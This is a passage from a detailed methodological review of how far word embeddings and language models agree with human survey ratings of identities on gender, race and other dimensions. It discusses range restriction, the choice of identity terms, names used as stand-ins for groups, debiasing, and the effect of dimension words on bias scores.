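The dimension can still matter when the method is supervised. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted GloVe vectors to human ratings of up to 13,915 English words. The correlation with these ratings was 0.73 for valence (how pleasant a word is), 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. These scales roughly correspond to Evaluation, Potency and Activity, and their order matches Joseph and Morgan's results. However, the gap between the highest and lowest correlations is only 0.15, and they are not directly comparable with Joseph and Morgan's because they measure how well the method fits the ratings it learned from.

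Joseph and Morgan used four lists of identities, but they did not vary the list while keeping everything else the same. This matters because their own list suits some dimensions better than others. It includes six identities for each of five institutions, but none specifically for education or religion, which they added to the survey later. Those two have the lowest agreement of the seven institutions in the chart. Age had its own group of identities and still had low agreement, so having a group is not enough to ensure high agreement.

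The choice of survey questions also favoured gender over race. In a pilot study, respondents were confused by questions such as what percentage of White people are White. Joseph and Morgan therefore dropped the race questions for "Asian", "Arab" and three other racial or ethnic identities, and the gender question for six words such as "man" and "lady". But they kept the gender question for "mother", "brother" and other family words. As a result, the gender scale still included several identities whose position follows from their definition, while the racial scales no longer included any.

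Joseph and Morgan describe the results as largely consistent across the four sets of ratings. But Bolukbasi and colleagues' data cover only gender, so they cannot show whether agreement varies between dimensions. The other two earlier sets allow comparisons only among personality traits or among affective dimensions. Only the new survey of 56 identities allows the comparison between race and institutions, where the differences are largest. The contrast between race and gender has separate support. Joseph and Morgan note that Garg and colleagues had found correlations with survey data of 0.65 for gender but only 0.15 for ethnicity.

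All 247 respondents in the new survey were US online workers, and Joseph and Morgan did not record their demographics. They assumed that people who share a national culture mostly agree in their beliefs about identities, though they acknowledge many counterexamples. If groups disagree about how powerful a police officer is, for instance, the average rating may describe none of them well. The study also can't show whether the same dimensions would do well in another country or language.

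### Later tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full regression on newer embeddings or language models. Two studies repeat parts of it.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline) tests the vectors that language models assign to words before processing a text. It compares people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with the words' projections in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each scale has ten pairs of opposites as dimension words. The ratings come from a US survey of 1,750 people, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

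In the Gemma models, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 on the worst scales to 0.7 on the best, so the dimension still made a large difference, of around 0.4. The correlations were somewhat weaker in the other two model families.

The same study also tried one change to the measurement, called whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. Whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%, or by 0.06 to 0.14 for correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. This is probably because people's ratings overlap. For example, things that people consider soft also tend to seem kind to them, and whitening removes some of that overlap from the vectors.

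This fits Joseph and Morgan's ordering, since the dimension had a larger effect than the processing of the vectors. But the study didn't compare position formulas or alternative sets of dimension words, and many of its words, such as "winter" and "tornado", are not identities. The researchers also dropped twelve of the survey's forty scales, some because they were too similar to others, and some because the ratings varied too much or there were too few pairs of opposites. Keeping the latter group might have widened the gap between the best and worst scales.

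The other study, which Joseph co-wrote, stays closer to the original survey. In *Measuring Dimensions of Self-Presentation in Twitter Bios and their Links to Misinformation Sharing*, Madani, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) asked 140 people to rate 250 identities common in Twitter profiles on gender, age and partisanship (how likely someone is to be a Democrat or a Republican). They used RIPA throughout, so the study tests the effect of the embedding model and the dimension, but not of the formula.

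The study compared three existing language models, BERT, RoBERTa and Sentence-BERT, with three models trained on about 3.5 million Twitter profiles. One was a version of word2vec that treated each profile as a text and each identity in it as a word. It gives two identities similar vectors if they appear in the profiles of similar people, even if writers would not use them in similar sentences. The other two were BERT and Sentence-BERT, trained further on the profiles.

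The benefit of the new training depended on the dimension. All three new models agreed with the survey significantly better than the existing ones on partisanship, where the improvement was largest. Two of the three did so on gender, and none did on age. An average effect for each model, like the one in Joseph and Morgan's regression, would hide these differences.

Madani and colleagues then tested whole profiles instead of single identities, using 1,300 profiles and adding religiosity as a fourth dimension. They compared dimension words based on earlier research and intuition with words they had found by reading Twitter profiles. In the existing version of Sentence-BERT, the words from Twitter significantly raised agreement for age but lowered it for gender. In the further-trained version, the choice of words made no significant difference for either dimension.

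## Why are some dimensions captured better than others?

Embeddings agree best with surveys on dimensions where identities' average ratings differ widely. Across the seventeen dimensions in their survey, Joseph and Morgan found a correlation of 0.91 between the variance of these average ratings and the dimension's coefficient in their regression, which is its effect on survey agreement. They also argue that people rely on the high-variance dimensions when deciding what to call someone. The correlation with variance may be largely a statistical effect, and the published figures can't show whether people's reliance on these dimensions also contributes to the agreement.

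### Ratings that hardly differ

Variance here means how far apart the averages for different identities are, not how much respondents disagree about a single identity. On the gender slider, the averages for "brother" and "mother" are near opposite ends. On the question about what percentage of people with an identity are Black, no identity averaged above 47.3%, so the averages covered less than half the scale.

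When people see little difference between identities on a dimension, the correlation falls because errors make up more of the variation. Another fifteen respondents would give slightly different average ratings, and a word's vector reflects many contexts that have nothing to do with the dimension. These errors don't shrink along with the real differences. Halving every rating would also narrow the range, but the correlation would stay the same because the errors in the ratings would be halved too.

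Kozlowski and colleagues had noticed the pattern earlier, in ratings published in 1958 by the psychologists Jenkins, Russell and Suci. The ratings, by 30 college students, covered 360 common words on twenty scales. Kozlowski's team compared the ratings for 349 of the words with an embedding model trained on books from the 1950s. All twenty correlations were positive and statistically significant, and six were above 0.60, including those for kind–cruel and good–bad. The lower correlations generally came from scales on which the ratings varied less. On rounded–angular, for example, the students had put most words near the middle.

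They also ran a survey of their own, in which 398 US workers on Mechanical Turk rated 59 items from 0 to 100 on class, gender and race. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, sports, music genres and first names. (One question asked how working class or upper class a steak is.) The correlations with three embedding models were:

| Embedding model | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
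| word2vec, Google Books | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| GloVe, web crawl | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Variance can't explain the differences within the race column, because the ratings are the same in every row, apart from one first name that was missing from the Google Books model. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the books include a lot of technical and scientific writing with few racial associations. They also converted the books to lowercase, which left five pairs of dimension words for race instead of seven, and lowercase "black" and "white" often refer to colours. So a dimension with plenty of variance can still show low agreement if the text or the dimension words are wrong for it.

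A comparison within the Google News model supports the variance account more directly. Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of items from the same category whose race ratings clearly differed, and checked whether the model ordered them correctly. It did so for 94.7% of the pairs of first names, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 32.46 points. For clothes, whose ratings had a standard deviation of only 4.68 points, it ordered 55.0% correctly, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The model and the dimension words were the same for both categories.

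### How far a narrow range can lower a correlation

Psychologists who evaluate entrance exams call this problem range restriction. A university knows how well its own students do, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. The students all had fairly high exam scores, so the exam seems to predict success less well than it would among all applicants. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula, by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, for estimating the correlation in the full group from the one in the restricted group. Solved in the other direction, it shows how much a restriction lowers a correlation:

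r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, r' is the correlation in the restricted group, and u is the standard deviation of the ratings in the restricted group divided by that in the full group.

The formula comes from splitting the variance in the embedding positions into two parts. If the ratings and positions both have a standard deviation of 1, a share r² of the variance in positions is linearly related to the ratings, and the remaining 1 − r² is error. Keeping only a set of identities whose ratings have u times the original standard deviation shrinks the first part to r²u² but leaves the error at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of the first part's share of the total.

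With a full correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| Spread of ratings compared with the full group (u) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 |

The embedding is the same in the first and last rows. Every remaining word keeps its vector and bias score, and only the survey agreement changes. The first row shows the opposite effect, which occurs when researchers favour extreme cases. Kozlowski and colleagues chose their 59 items partly to ensure high variance, so their correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen words.

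Thorndike's formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the errors are equally large everywhere along it. Real data can come close to this. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests. Their scores had a correlation of 0.66. Among those with more than 1,200 points on the SAT, the spread of SAT scores was 51% of the original and the correlation was 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

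We can be less sure that the formula applies to Joseph and Morgan's dimensions, because they compared gender with race, not a narrow set of gender ratings with a wide one, and a point on the gender slider isn't equivalent to a percentage point on the race question. The differences they found are also very large. For range restriction alone to lower a correlation from 0.8 to 0.2, the standard deviation of the ratings would have to fall to about 15% of its original value. Joseph and Morgan did not correct for range restriction, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between dimensions would remain after a correction.

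Some of the gap may come from unreliable ratings, since an embedding can't be expected to match an average that would change with the next group of raters. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) had 25 people rate the members of a category on one property at a time, such as animals by size or professions by gender. They used the agreement between raters to estimate a limit on how closely any embedding could match the average ratings. They dropped four of the 56 combinations of category and property, including cities by temperature and clothing by size, because the raters agreed so little. Joseph and Morgan did not estimate such a limit for each dimension.

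The type of property seems to matter less, at least for objects. In *Context Matters* (2019), the average correlation with human ratings was 0.570 for concrete features and 0.517 for subjective ones. Poorly chosen dimension words are a more plausible explanation. Erk and Apidianaki got better results by adding human ratings, which suggests that vectors can contain information the dimension words miss.

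### Garg's figures for gender and ethnicity

Joseph and Morgan cite figures of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity from Garg and colleagues. In the original paper, these are values of r², the share of variance that a straight line accounts for, not correlations. The correlations are their square roots, about 0.81 and 0.38. The gap is still large, but the ethnicity result is considerably better than it looked.

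The two figures also come from very different tests. For gender, Garg and colleagues compared the Google News model with present-day crowd workers' ratings of occupations. For ethnicity, they used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 that recorded what percentage of Princeton students applied words such as "industrious" and "superstitious" to Chinese people. They compared these percentages with models trained on text from the same decades, using Chinese surnames as dimension words. The two tests therefore differed in the words measured, the respondents, the period and the embedding models, as well as in the dimension.

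In a fairer test, Garg and colleagues compared gender associations for 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", in surveys from 1977 and 1990 with those in models trained on text from those decades. The lower of the two r² values was 0.095, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. For adjectives and historical text, the models did not clearly capture gender better than ethnicity.

### Do people use these dimensions to label each other?

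Sociologists and psychologists consider both gender and race highly salient, meaning that people notice them almost automatically and use them to categorize others. If salience in this general sense led to high survey agreement, agreement should be about as high for race as for gender. Joseph and Morgan therefore measured salience more narrowly, by testing which dimensions people use to match identities with one another.

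They put 40 questions to each of 402 people who had not taken part in the ratings survey. In half the questions, respondents chose which of four identities was most likely to be seen with a given one, such as "mother". In the other half, they chose which of the four was most likely to describe the same person. For "mother", the options might be "adult", "sister", "son" and "lady". About 40% of the time, respondents said all the options were equally likely or unlikely, which left 9,597 usable answers.

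For each type of question, a logistic regression then predicted whether a respondent would choose an option, based on how far apart the two identities were on each of the seventeen dimensions. Evaluation strongly affected answers to the questions about the same person, because respondents rarely expected someone to hold both a "good" identity and a "bad" one. Potency had the opposite effect in the questions about who is seen with whom, where respondents tended to pair powerful identities with less powerful ones. Joseph and Morgan used the larger of a dimension's two coefficients as the measure of its importance.

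Importance and variance had a correlation of 0.86. The axis labels and main text show that the chart compares these two quantities, although its caption lists the regression coefficients for survey agreement in place of variance. Joseph and Morgan therefore link importance to agreement only indirectly: important dimensions have high variance, and high-variance dimensions have high agreement.

If the published correlations of variance with agreement (0.91) and with importance (0.86) cover the same seventeen dimensions, the correlation between importance and agreement must be between 0.57 and 0.99. It would be 0.78 (0.91 × 0.86) if importance were related to agreement only through variance. A much higher value would suggest that salience contributes independently of variance, but Joseph and Morgan don't report the correlation.

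There is also reason to expect importance and variance to go together, since both come from the same ratings of the same identities. If respondents think bankers, dentists and judges are about equally likely to be Asian, that belief can't help them choose between the three, however much attention they pay to race in daily life. Joseph and Morgan put the ratings for all the dimensions on a common scale before running the logistic regressions, so a dimension didn't gain importance just because its slider used larger numbers. But rescaling doesn't create differences where respondents see none, and when ratings span a narrow range, it magnifies the errors along with the real differences.

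Salience could still have an effect through the text, since people who sort others by gender may also write about gender more often, which would give an embedding more training data on it. To test this, researchers would need to separate salience from variance, for example by comparing two dimensions with equally spread and equally reliable ratings, only one of which people use to label each other. If the salient one still had higher agreement, variance could not be the reason. Kozlowski and colleagues give a reason not to equate the two, pointing out that a subtle association may have serious consequences for how people act and that variance is a poor guide to social significance.

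### From whole dimensions to single beliefs

A correlation for a whole dimension doesn't show which identities the embedding gets right, so Joseph and Morgan also tested individual beliefs, such as the age people associate with boys. They found all the identities that respondents clearly considered younger or older than boys, requiring the two averages to differ by more than their standard errors combined. They then calculated the share of these identities that the embedding placed on the correct side of "boy". Random placement would give 50% on average.

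| Source of ratings | Average share in the correct order |
|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 82.1% |
| Joseph and Morgan | 74.9% |
| Smith-Lovin and Robinson | 72.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 71.4% |

These figures are optimistic, because Joseph and Morgan used only the combination of embedding model, dimension words and formula that had the highest correlation with the survey for each dimension. With twelve models and seven formulas, that is the best of at least 84 combinations, although many of them are very similar. A researcher without survey data wouldn't know which one to choose. For comparison, if ratings and positions both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.32, the average over all combinations, puts only about 60% of pairs in the correct order. Getting 75% right takes a correlation of about 0.71. (Leaving out close pairs, as Joseph and Morgan did, makes the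 task somewhat easier.)

The share of pairs in the correct order was almost 100% for identities at the extremes of a dimension and varied widely for those in the middle. Much of this is because an identity at the far end of a dimension is a long way from most of the others, while one in the middle has close neighbours on both sides, and close neighbours are more easily put in the wrong order. Suppose the embedding places each identity with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Two identities that are really 3 units apart will be in the correct order 98% of the time, but two that are half a unit apart only 64% of the time.

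Joseph and Morgan tested four possible explanations for why embeddings capture some beliefs better than others: how far the belief is from the middle of the dimension, how much respondents disagree, how common the word is, and how many meanings it has. Together, the four factors accounted for about 32% of the variation in their own data and between 17% and 34% in the other three datasets. Only distance from the middle was a consistent predictor across all four datasets. Even that pattern did not hold at the extremes of Smith-Lovin and Robinson's data, apparently because of a few outliers on Evaluation.

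They nevertheless conclude that embeddings accurately capture beliefs that are both extreme and widely shared. The evidence is weaker for "widely shared" than for "extreme". They point out that extreme averages usually go with low disagreement, since an identity can average the top of a scale only if everyone puts it there. But disagreement did not consistently predict accuracy once the regression accounted for distance.

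Much of the variation also remains unexplained. For example, Joseph and Morgan don't know why the embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly on the Black dimension but did poorly on "liberal", even though the three words are similar on the other factors tested.

They suggest that researchers who study stereotypes may be safest using only the most extreme results from an embedding. However, their test shows that the embedding does well on identities that are extreme in the survey, and researchers without a survey can only see which identities are extreme in the embedding, some of them by error. If the relation is a straight line, an identity 2 standard deviations from the average in the embedding will, on average, be 2r standard deviations from the average in the survey, where r is the correlation between the two. That is 1.6 when r is 0.8, but only 0.64 when r is 0.32. On a poorly captured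 dimension, many of the identities that look most stereotyped in the embedding will be ones that people consider fairly ordinary.

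## How much does the choice of identity terms change the result?

An embedding can correlate with survey responses for one list of identities and hardly at all for another, even on the same dimension. The clearest example is a version of the Google News model that Bolukbasi and colleagues altered to remove gender bias. Joseph and Morgan compared beliefs about gender with positions in the altered model and found a correlation of only 0.05 for the occupations in Bolukbasi and colleagues' data (p = 0.84), but 0.4 for the identities in Joseph and Morgan's own survey (p < 0.05). The choice of words can also change the bias score itself, especially when researchers use personal names to represent groups.

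### One repaired embedding, two lists

Bolukbasi and colleagues' repair, hard debiasing, removes the gender direction from every neutral word, so "nurse" has a gender score of zero. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked the result by having the model generate analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes before debiasing and 6% after it. Joseph and Morgan object that tests of debiasing deal almost exclusively with occupations and gender. They take the correlation of 0.4 to show that measuring other identities is enough to reveal the bias again.

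But some of that 0.4 may be gender that Bolukbasi and colleagues kept on purpose. Their algorithm doesn't neutralize words that are gendered by definition, and their list of 218 such words includes "mother", "father", "son", "daughter", "brother" and "sister". All six are among the 50 identities for which Joseph and Morgan had both gender ratings and vectors, and respondents rated them as the three most male and the three most female identities.

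Six family words with extreme ratings can produce a high correlation even when the embedding contains no gender stereotypes about the other 44 identities. Suppose the ratings run from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female), the family words are rated −0.9 or 0.9, and the other 44 ratings are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the embedding places the family words at −1 or 1 and all the others at exactly zero, the correlation is 0.80. If it scatters the others at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is still about 0.47.

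The low correlation for occupations is also unsurprising, since the algorithm sets the gender scores of neutral words to zero. Together, the two results may show only that the algorithm worked as designed on neutral words and left family words unchanged. Recalculating the 0.4 without the six family words, using Joseph and Morgan's public data, would settle this.

The p-value for the occupations is also puzzling, because a correlation of 0.05 across all 287 of them would have a p-value of about 0.40, not the published 0.84. The published value would fit a list of about 20 words, but Joseph and Morgan don't say how many they used. With 20 words, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from −0.40 to 0.48, so the difference between the two lists could easily be chance, although the same difference would be statistically significant with 287 words.

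The two surveys also asked different questions, one about stereotypes and the other about how often people with a given identity are male or female. The comparison changes both the words and the ratings, and it covers only one dimension in one altered model. This is a good reason to test debiasing on more than occupations, but it can't show how much identity lists matter in general.

### The identities missing from the survey

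Joseph and Morgan's finding that embeddings capture gender better than race also depends on their list of identities. Dropping the race question for five identities and the gender question for six removed some of the most extreme points from both scales, but the six family words stayed on the gender scale.

In the invented ratings above, the family words account for 64% of the variance in gender. Leaving them out would cut the standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.25. By the range restriction formula, that would lower a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.65.

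For race, the omission has the opposite effect. Suppose respondents think the 51 remaining identities are 18% Black on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Adding "Black" at 95% and the other four racial and ethnic identities at 3% would raise the standard deviation to 13.4 points. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.4 would become 0.59.

However, restoring the missing questions would not help much. A high rating for how many Black people are Black would raise the correlation without measuring any stereotype. Dropping the family words from the gender scale would make the comparison fairer. Gender would probably still show a high correlation, because Garg and colleagues found high agreement using only occupations.

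Joseph and Morgan recognize that the order of the dimensions depends on the list of identities. Choosing only heavily racialized identities with little gender association, they write, "might well reverse the positions of racialized dimensions and gender". They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since the Google News model in Kozlowski and colleagues' study ordered first names by race far more accurately than it ordered clothes.

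The regression therefore ranks dimensions only for particular lists of identities. It doesn't show that embeddings capture gender better than race in general. This is consistent with the claim that what researchers measure matters, since the identities are part of what they measure. But a researcher who plans to study race with a different list can't assume that the accuracy reported for race will apply.

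### Opposite scores from the same model

Bias scores can change even more visibly than survey agreement. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, repeated an earlier test of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The test hides a gendered word in a sentence about someone's profession. It then measures how much the profession raises or lowers the model's probability for male words compared with female ones. The three lists contained 20 professions each, selected using US employment statistics:

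| Professions | Bias score (positive = male) |
|---|---|
| mostly male | 1.00 |
| balanced | 0.41 |
| mostly female | −0.83 |

All three rows use the same model and sentence templates. The opposite signs are what one would expect if BERT has learned which jobs men and women do, but they also show why a single average for "occupations" is hard to interpret. A list with equal numbers from each group would score about 0.19, and changing the mix could move the score almost anywhere between −0.83 and 1.00.

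Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the choice of target words has little influence and that sentence templates matter more. The template effect is large. For words describing empathy, BERT-large scored 2.49 with one group of templates and 0.07 with another. But their conclusion about target words seems to rest on a test that varied the gendered words, such as "daughter" and "son", rather than the words whose gender association they were measuring.

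The scores changed considerably when the researchers added negative traits to a list of positive ones, reversing the sign for the negative traits so that the scores would be comparable. In RoBERTa-large, the score for serenity went from −1.00 to −0.08. These words describe traits, not identities, but here too the list largely determines the average.

### Names as stand-ins for groups

Many tests of racial bias use first names to represent groups, but names differ in more than race. The racial version of Caliskan and colleagues' WEAT, for instance, compares how close African American and European American names are to pleasant and unpleasant words.

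van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, applied this test to tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets for a good embedding model of their own. The researchers therefore trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets from all the areas, and then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times and averaged the scores. Higher scores mean that Black names are closer to unpleasant words.

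They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table shows the standardized coefficients, which in the first column are ordinary correlations:

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
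| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations in the first column are statistically significant, but only the first two appear to support the test. The other three are in the wrong direction, since scores were less anti-Black in areas with more racial resentment. None of the five remained significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones.

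Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name can therefore end up near unpleasant words regardless of what anyone writes about the people who have it. Black names are rarer on Twitter in areas with few Black residents, so an area's WEAT score partly depends on the share of its residents who are Black.

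The evidence is stronger for the attitude measures than for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 whether the researchers control for name frequency or for the Black share of the population. Losing statistical significance also doesn't prove that an association is zero. Still, the study shows that using the same names everywhere isn't enough to make scores comparable, because the names are common in some places and rare in others.

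Names also carry information about class and background. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, cites evidence that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if it is common among the group's highly educated mothers. A difference between two sets of names may therefore partly reflect class, region or when a family immigrated.

Controlling for frequency may not be enough for newer language models, which divide text into tokens that can be whole words or fragments. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined how 12 of the programs that do this, called tokenizers, handle first names from Florida voter records. In a set of 7,469 relatively common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. After adjustment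 for frequency and length, the odds for Black-associated names were still only 0.42 times those for White-associated ones. (Word2vec and GloVe don't have this particular problem, because they give each whole word its own vector.)

Some evidence suggests that the exact list of names matters little. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for health, salary and legal advice, adding a user's first name to each request. They used three lists of 200 names with little overlap and recorded how each name changed the answers compared with no name. For names from the same racial group, the changes correlated at about 0.99 between lists.

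However, the changes for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99. The models' responses apparently depended much more on whether the request included a name than on the race the name suggested, so the close agreement between lists doesn't show that they measure racial bias equally well. When Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through dialect or an explicit description such as "Black male", the estimated gap between Black and White users changed in size and sometimes in direction.

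Researchers can check whether a result depends on a single name by repeating the analysis with each name left out in turn. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, does this with thirty names, five for each combination of race and gender. The same check would work for any list of identity terms in an embedding, but it would not detect a problem that affects most of the terms, such as low frequency.

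### How much single words differ

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, estimate a separate result for every word. Their religion data pair each of 15 words for religious groups and related things, such as "muslim", "priest" and "torah", with each of 11 stereotype words, such as "greedy", giving 165 cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity). For comparison, they add neutral words and words that describe people without being stereotypes.

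Each group word gets four average distances: to stereotypes of its own group, to stereotypes of other groups, to the other words about people, and to neutral words. The model has two levels:

distance ~ Normal(average for this group word and type of word, σ)

average for this group word ~ Normal(overall average for this type of word, spread between group words)

The second line pulls each word's estimate towards the overall average, especially when there is little data on that word. The analysis starts by assuming that the overall averages are probably near 1, the distance between unrelated words, and updates this using the data. It produces a range of plausible values for each word and for the whole list.

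The ranges were often wide, and results differed so much from word to word that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak call the choice of group words "crucial". In all three embedding models they tested, religious words were not systematically closer to stereotypes of their own group than to those of other groups. But the words nearest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes of Muslims, while those nearest to "priest" were ordinary words about people. An average over the list would hide this difference.

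Part of the uncertainty comes from the small number of stereotype words, with only four for Jews, four for Muslims and three for Christians. The estimate for "rabbi" and stereotypes of Jews is therefore based on four distances. The results also depend on which group each stereotype is assigned to. In one embedding, "muslim" is closer to "conservative" than to "uneducated", but the list counts "conservative" as a stereotype of Christians. For these reasons, a wide range that includes zero difference is weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased.

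Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that a single WEAT effect size makes such results look too certain, because it averages over the attribute words before measuring the spread. Suppose individual distances vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the real gap between two groups of names is 0.05. The effect size is then about 1.1 with eight words in each attribute set and about 1.6 with 32. It rises even though the gap is the same, because averaging over more words reduces the spread that the formula divides by.

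A small p-value also doesn't show that another set of attribute words would give a similar result, because the permutation test always uses the same set.

Their simulation is less convincing. They generated random distances for two groups of eight words with no bias, and report that about 38% of samples had an effect size at least as extreme as their example of 1.27. But with independent random distances, the set-up they describe, the effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.52, so only about 1% of samples should be that extreme. An effect size of 1.81, which Caliskan and colleagues found for men's and women's names, would almost never occur. Short lists are a good reason for caution, but this kind of random variation can't explain the strongest WEAT results.

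Longer lists of identity terms would help. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that existing lists are often short, contain questionable words and rarely cover anything but gender. It proposes generating more words with a language model and favouring those that are common in the text. Choosing common words would avoid some of the problems with rare names, but the results might not apply to less common identities.

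Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also examined debiasing word by word, using an embedding trained on Reddit. For religion, the pattern for "muslim" stayed the same after hard debiasing, while "christian" and "jew" switched from being closer to one set of stereotypes to being closer to the other. The average distance between group words and stereotypes still rose from 0.859 to 0.934, which looks like an improvement. For race, the average distances to a group's own stereotypes and to those of other groups became more alike mainly because two words, "asian" and "asia", changed a lot.

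## How much do the words that define a dimension matter?

Replacing "she" and "he" with another gendered pair often changes whether an occupation looks male or female. Yet Joseph and Morgan found that the choice of dimension words had only a limited effect on survey agreement. Both findings can be true because a new pair can shift all the scores in the same direction, which changes many signs but not the correlation with a survey. Some word choices also change the order of the identities, which can greatly lower survey agreement.

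### Ten gender pairs and 320 professions

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) test this most directly in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They took ten pairs of dimension words from Bolukbasi and colleagues, including she/he, woman/man, mother/father, gal/guy and Mary/John. They used each pair to score 320 professions in the Google News model with the WEAT-style association, RIPA and a version of Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count.

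The sign of a score labels a profession as male or female. To see how often the ten pairs gave the same label, Zhang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here each gender pair counts as a rater. Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if they assigned their labels at random, in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

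Kappa was 0.45 for the WEAT-style association, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour count. If half the labels are male, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.45 means that two gender pairs give a profession the same label about 73% of the time. "Surgeon", for example, has a male RIPA score with she/he and a female one with woman/man. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same label under all ten pairs with the first two formulas, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbour count.

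These changes would matter little if they affected only words with scores near zero, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation, which they estimated from the bias scores of 48,088 common words. This happened in 69% of cases for the WEAT-style association, 66% for RIPA and 71% for the neighbour count.

That is surprisingly often, since two unrelated scores drawn from a normal distribution would differ by at least one standard deviation only about 48% of the time. So either the scores of professions are more spread out than those of ordinary words, or some gender pairs shift the professions' scores as a group.

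Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to be robust when two pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and gave man/woman and king/queen as an example. In Zhang and colleagues' test, switching between those two pairs changed the sign for 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%.

Plurals and capital letters also affected the sign. The table shows kappa for each kind of change. The first row compares all ten pairs at once, and the others are averages over the ten pairs:

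| Change | WEAT-style association | RIPA | Neighbour count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another gender pair | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gender pair capitalized ("She", "He") | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Profession in the plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession capitalized | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession in all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With she/he and the WEAT-style association, "surgeon" scores as male but "surgeons" scores as female. No obvious stereotype would explain this. Capitalizing she/he changed the results less than average, with a kappa of 0.65 for the same formula. For gal/guy, kappa was only 0.03, perhaps because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names.

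Switching between the two simplest formulas, the WEAT-style association and RIPA, mattered much less. When Zhang and colleagues kept the gender pair the same, their average kappa was 0.83. With a single pair, the two formulas can differ in sign only because RIPA uses the dimension words' vectors at their original lengths, which gives the longer vector more weight.

### Why the correlation can stay the same

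A change of dimension words can shift a whole list because the words on it have something in common. Let c be the average of all the identity vectors, r what is left of a particular identity's vector after subtracting c, and d the difference between the two dimension words. The identity's score is then

w · d = c · d + r · d

The first term is the same for every identity, so when a new gender pair changes it, the whole list moves up or down. But survey agreement depends only on the second term.

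Word vectors share a common part. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random pairs of words from the Google News model and found an average cosine of 0.13. The average would be about zero if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. The vectors for professions probably have more in common than those for random words.

Suppose that five identities have these survey ratings, from 0 (always male) to 100 (always female), and these scores from three gender pairs. All the numbers are invented, and positive scores mean female:

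| Identity | Survey | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 85 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| teacher | 70 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| lawyer | 45 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| surgeon | 30 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| plumber | 15 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| **Correlation with survey** | | **0.97** | **0.97** | **−0.17** |

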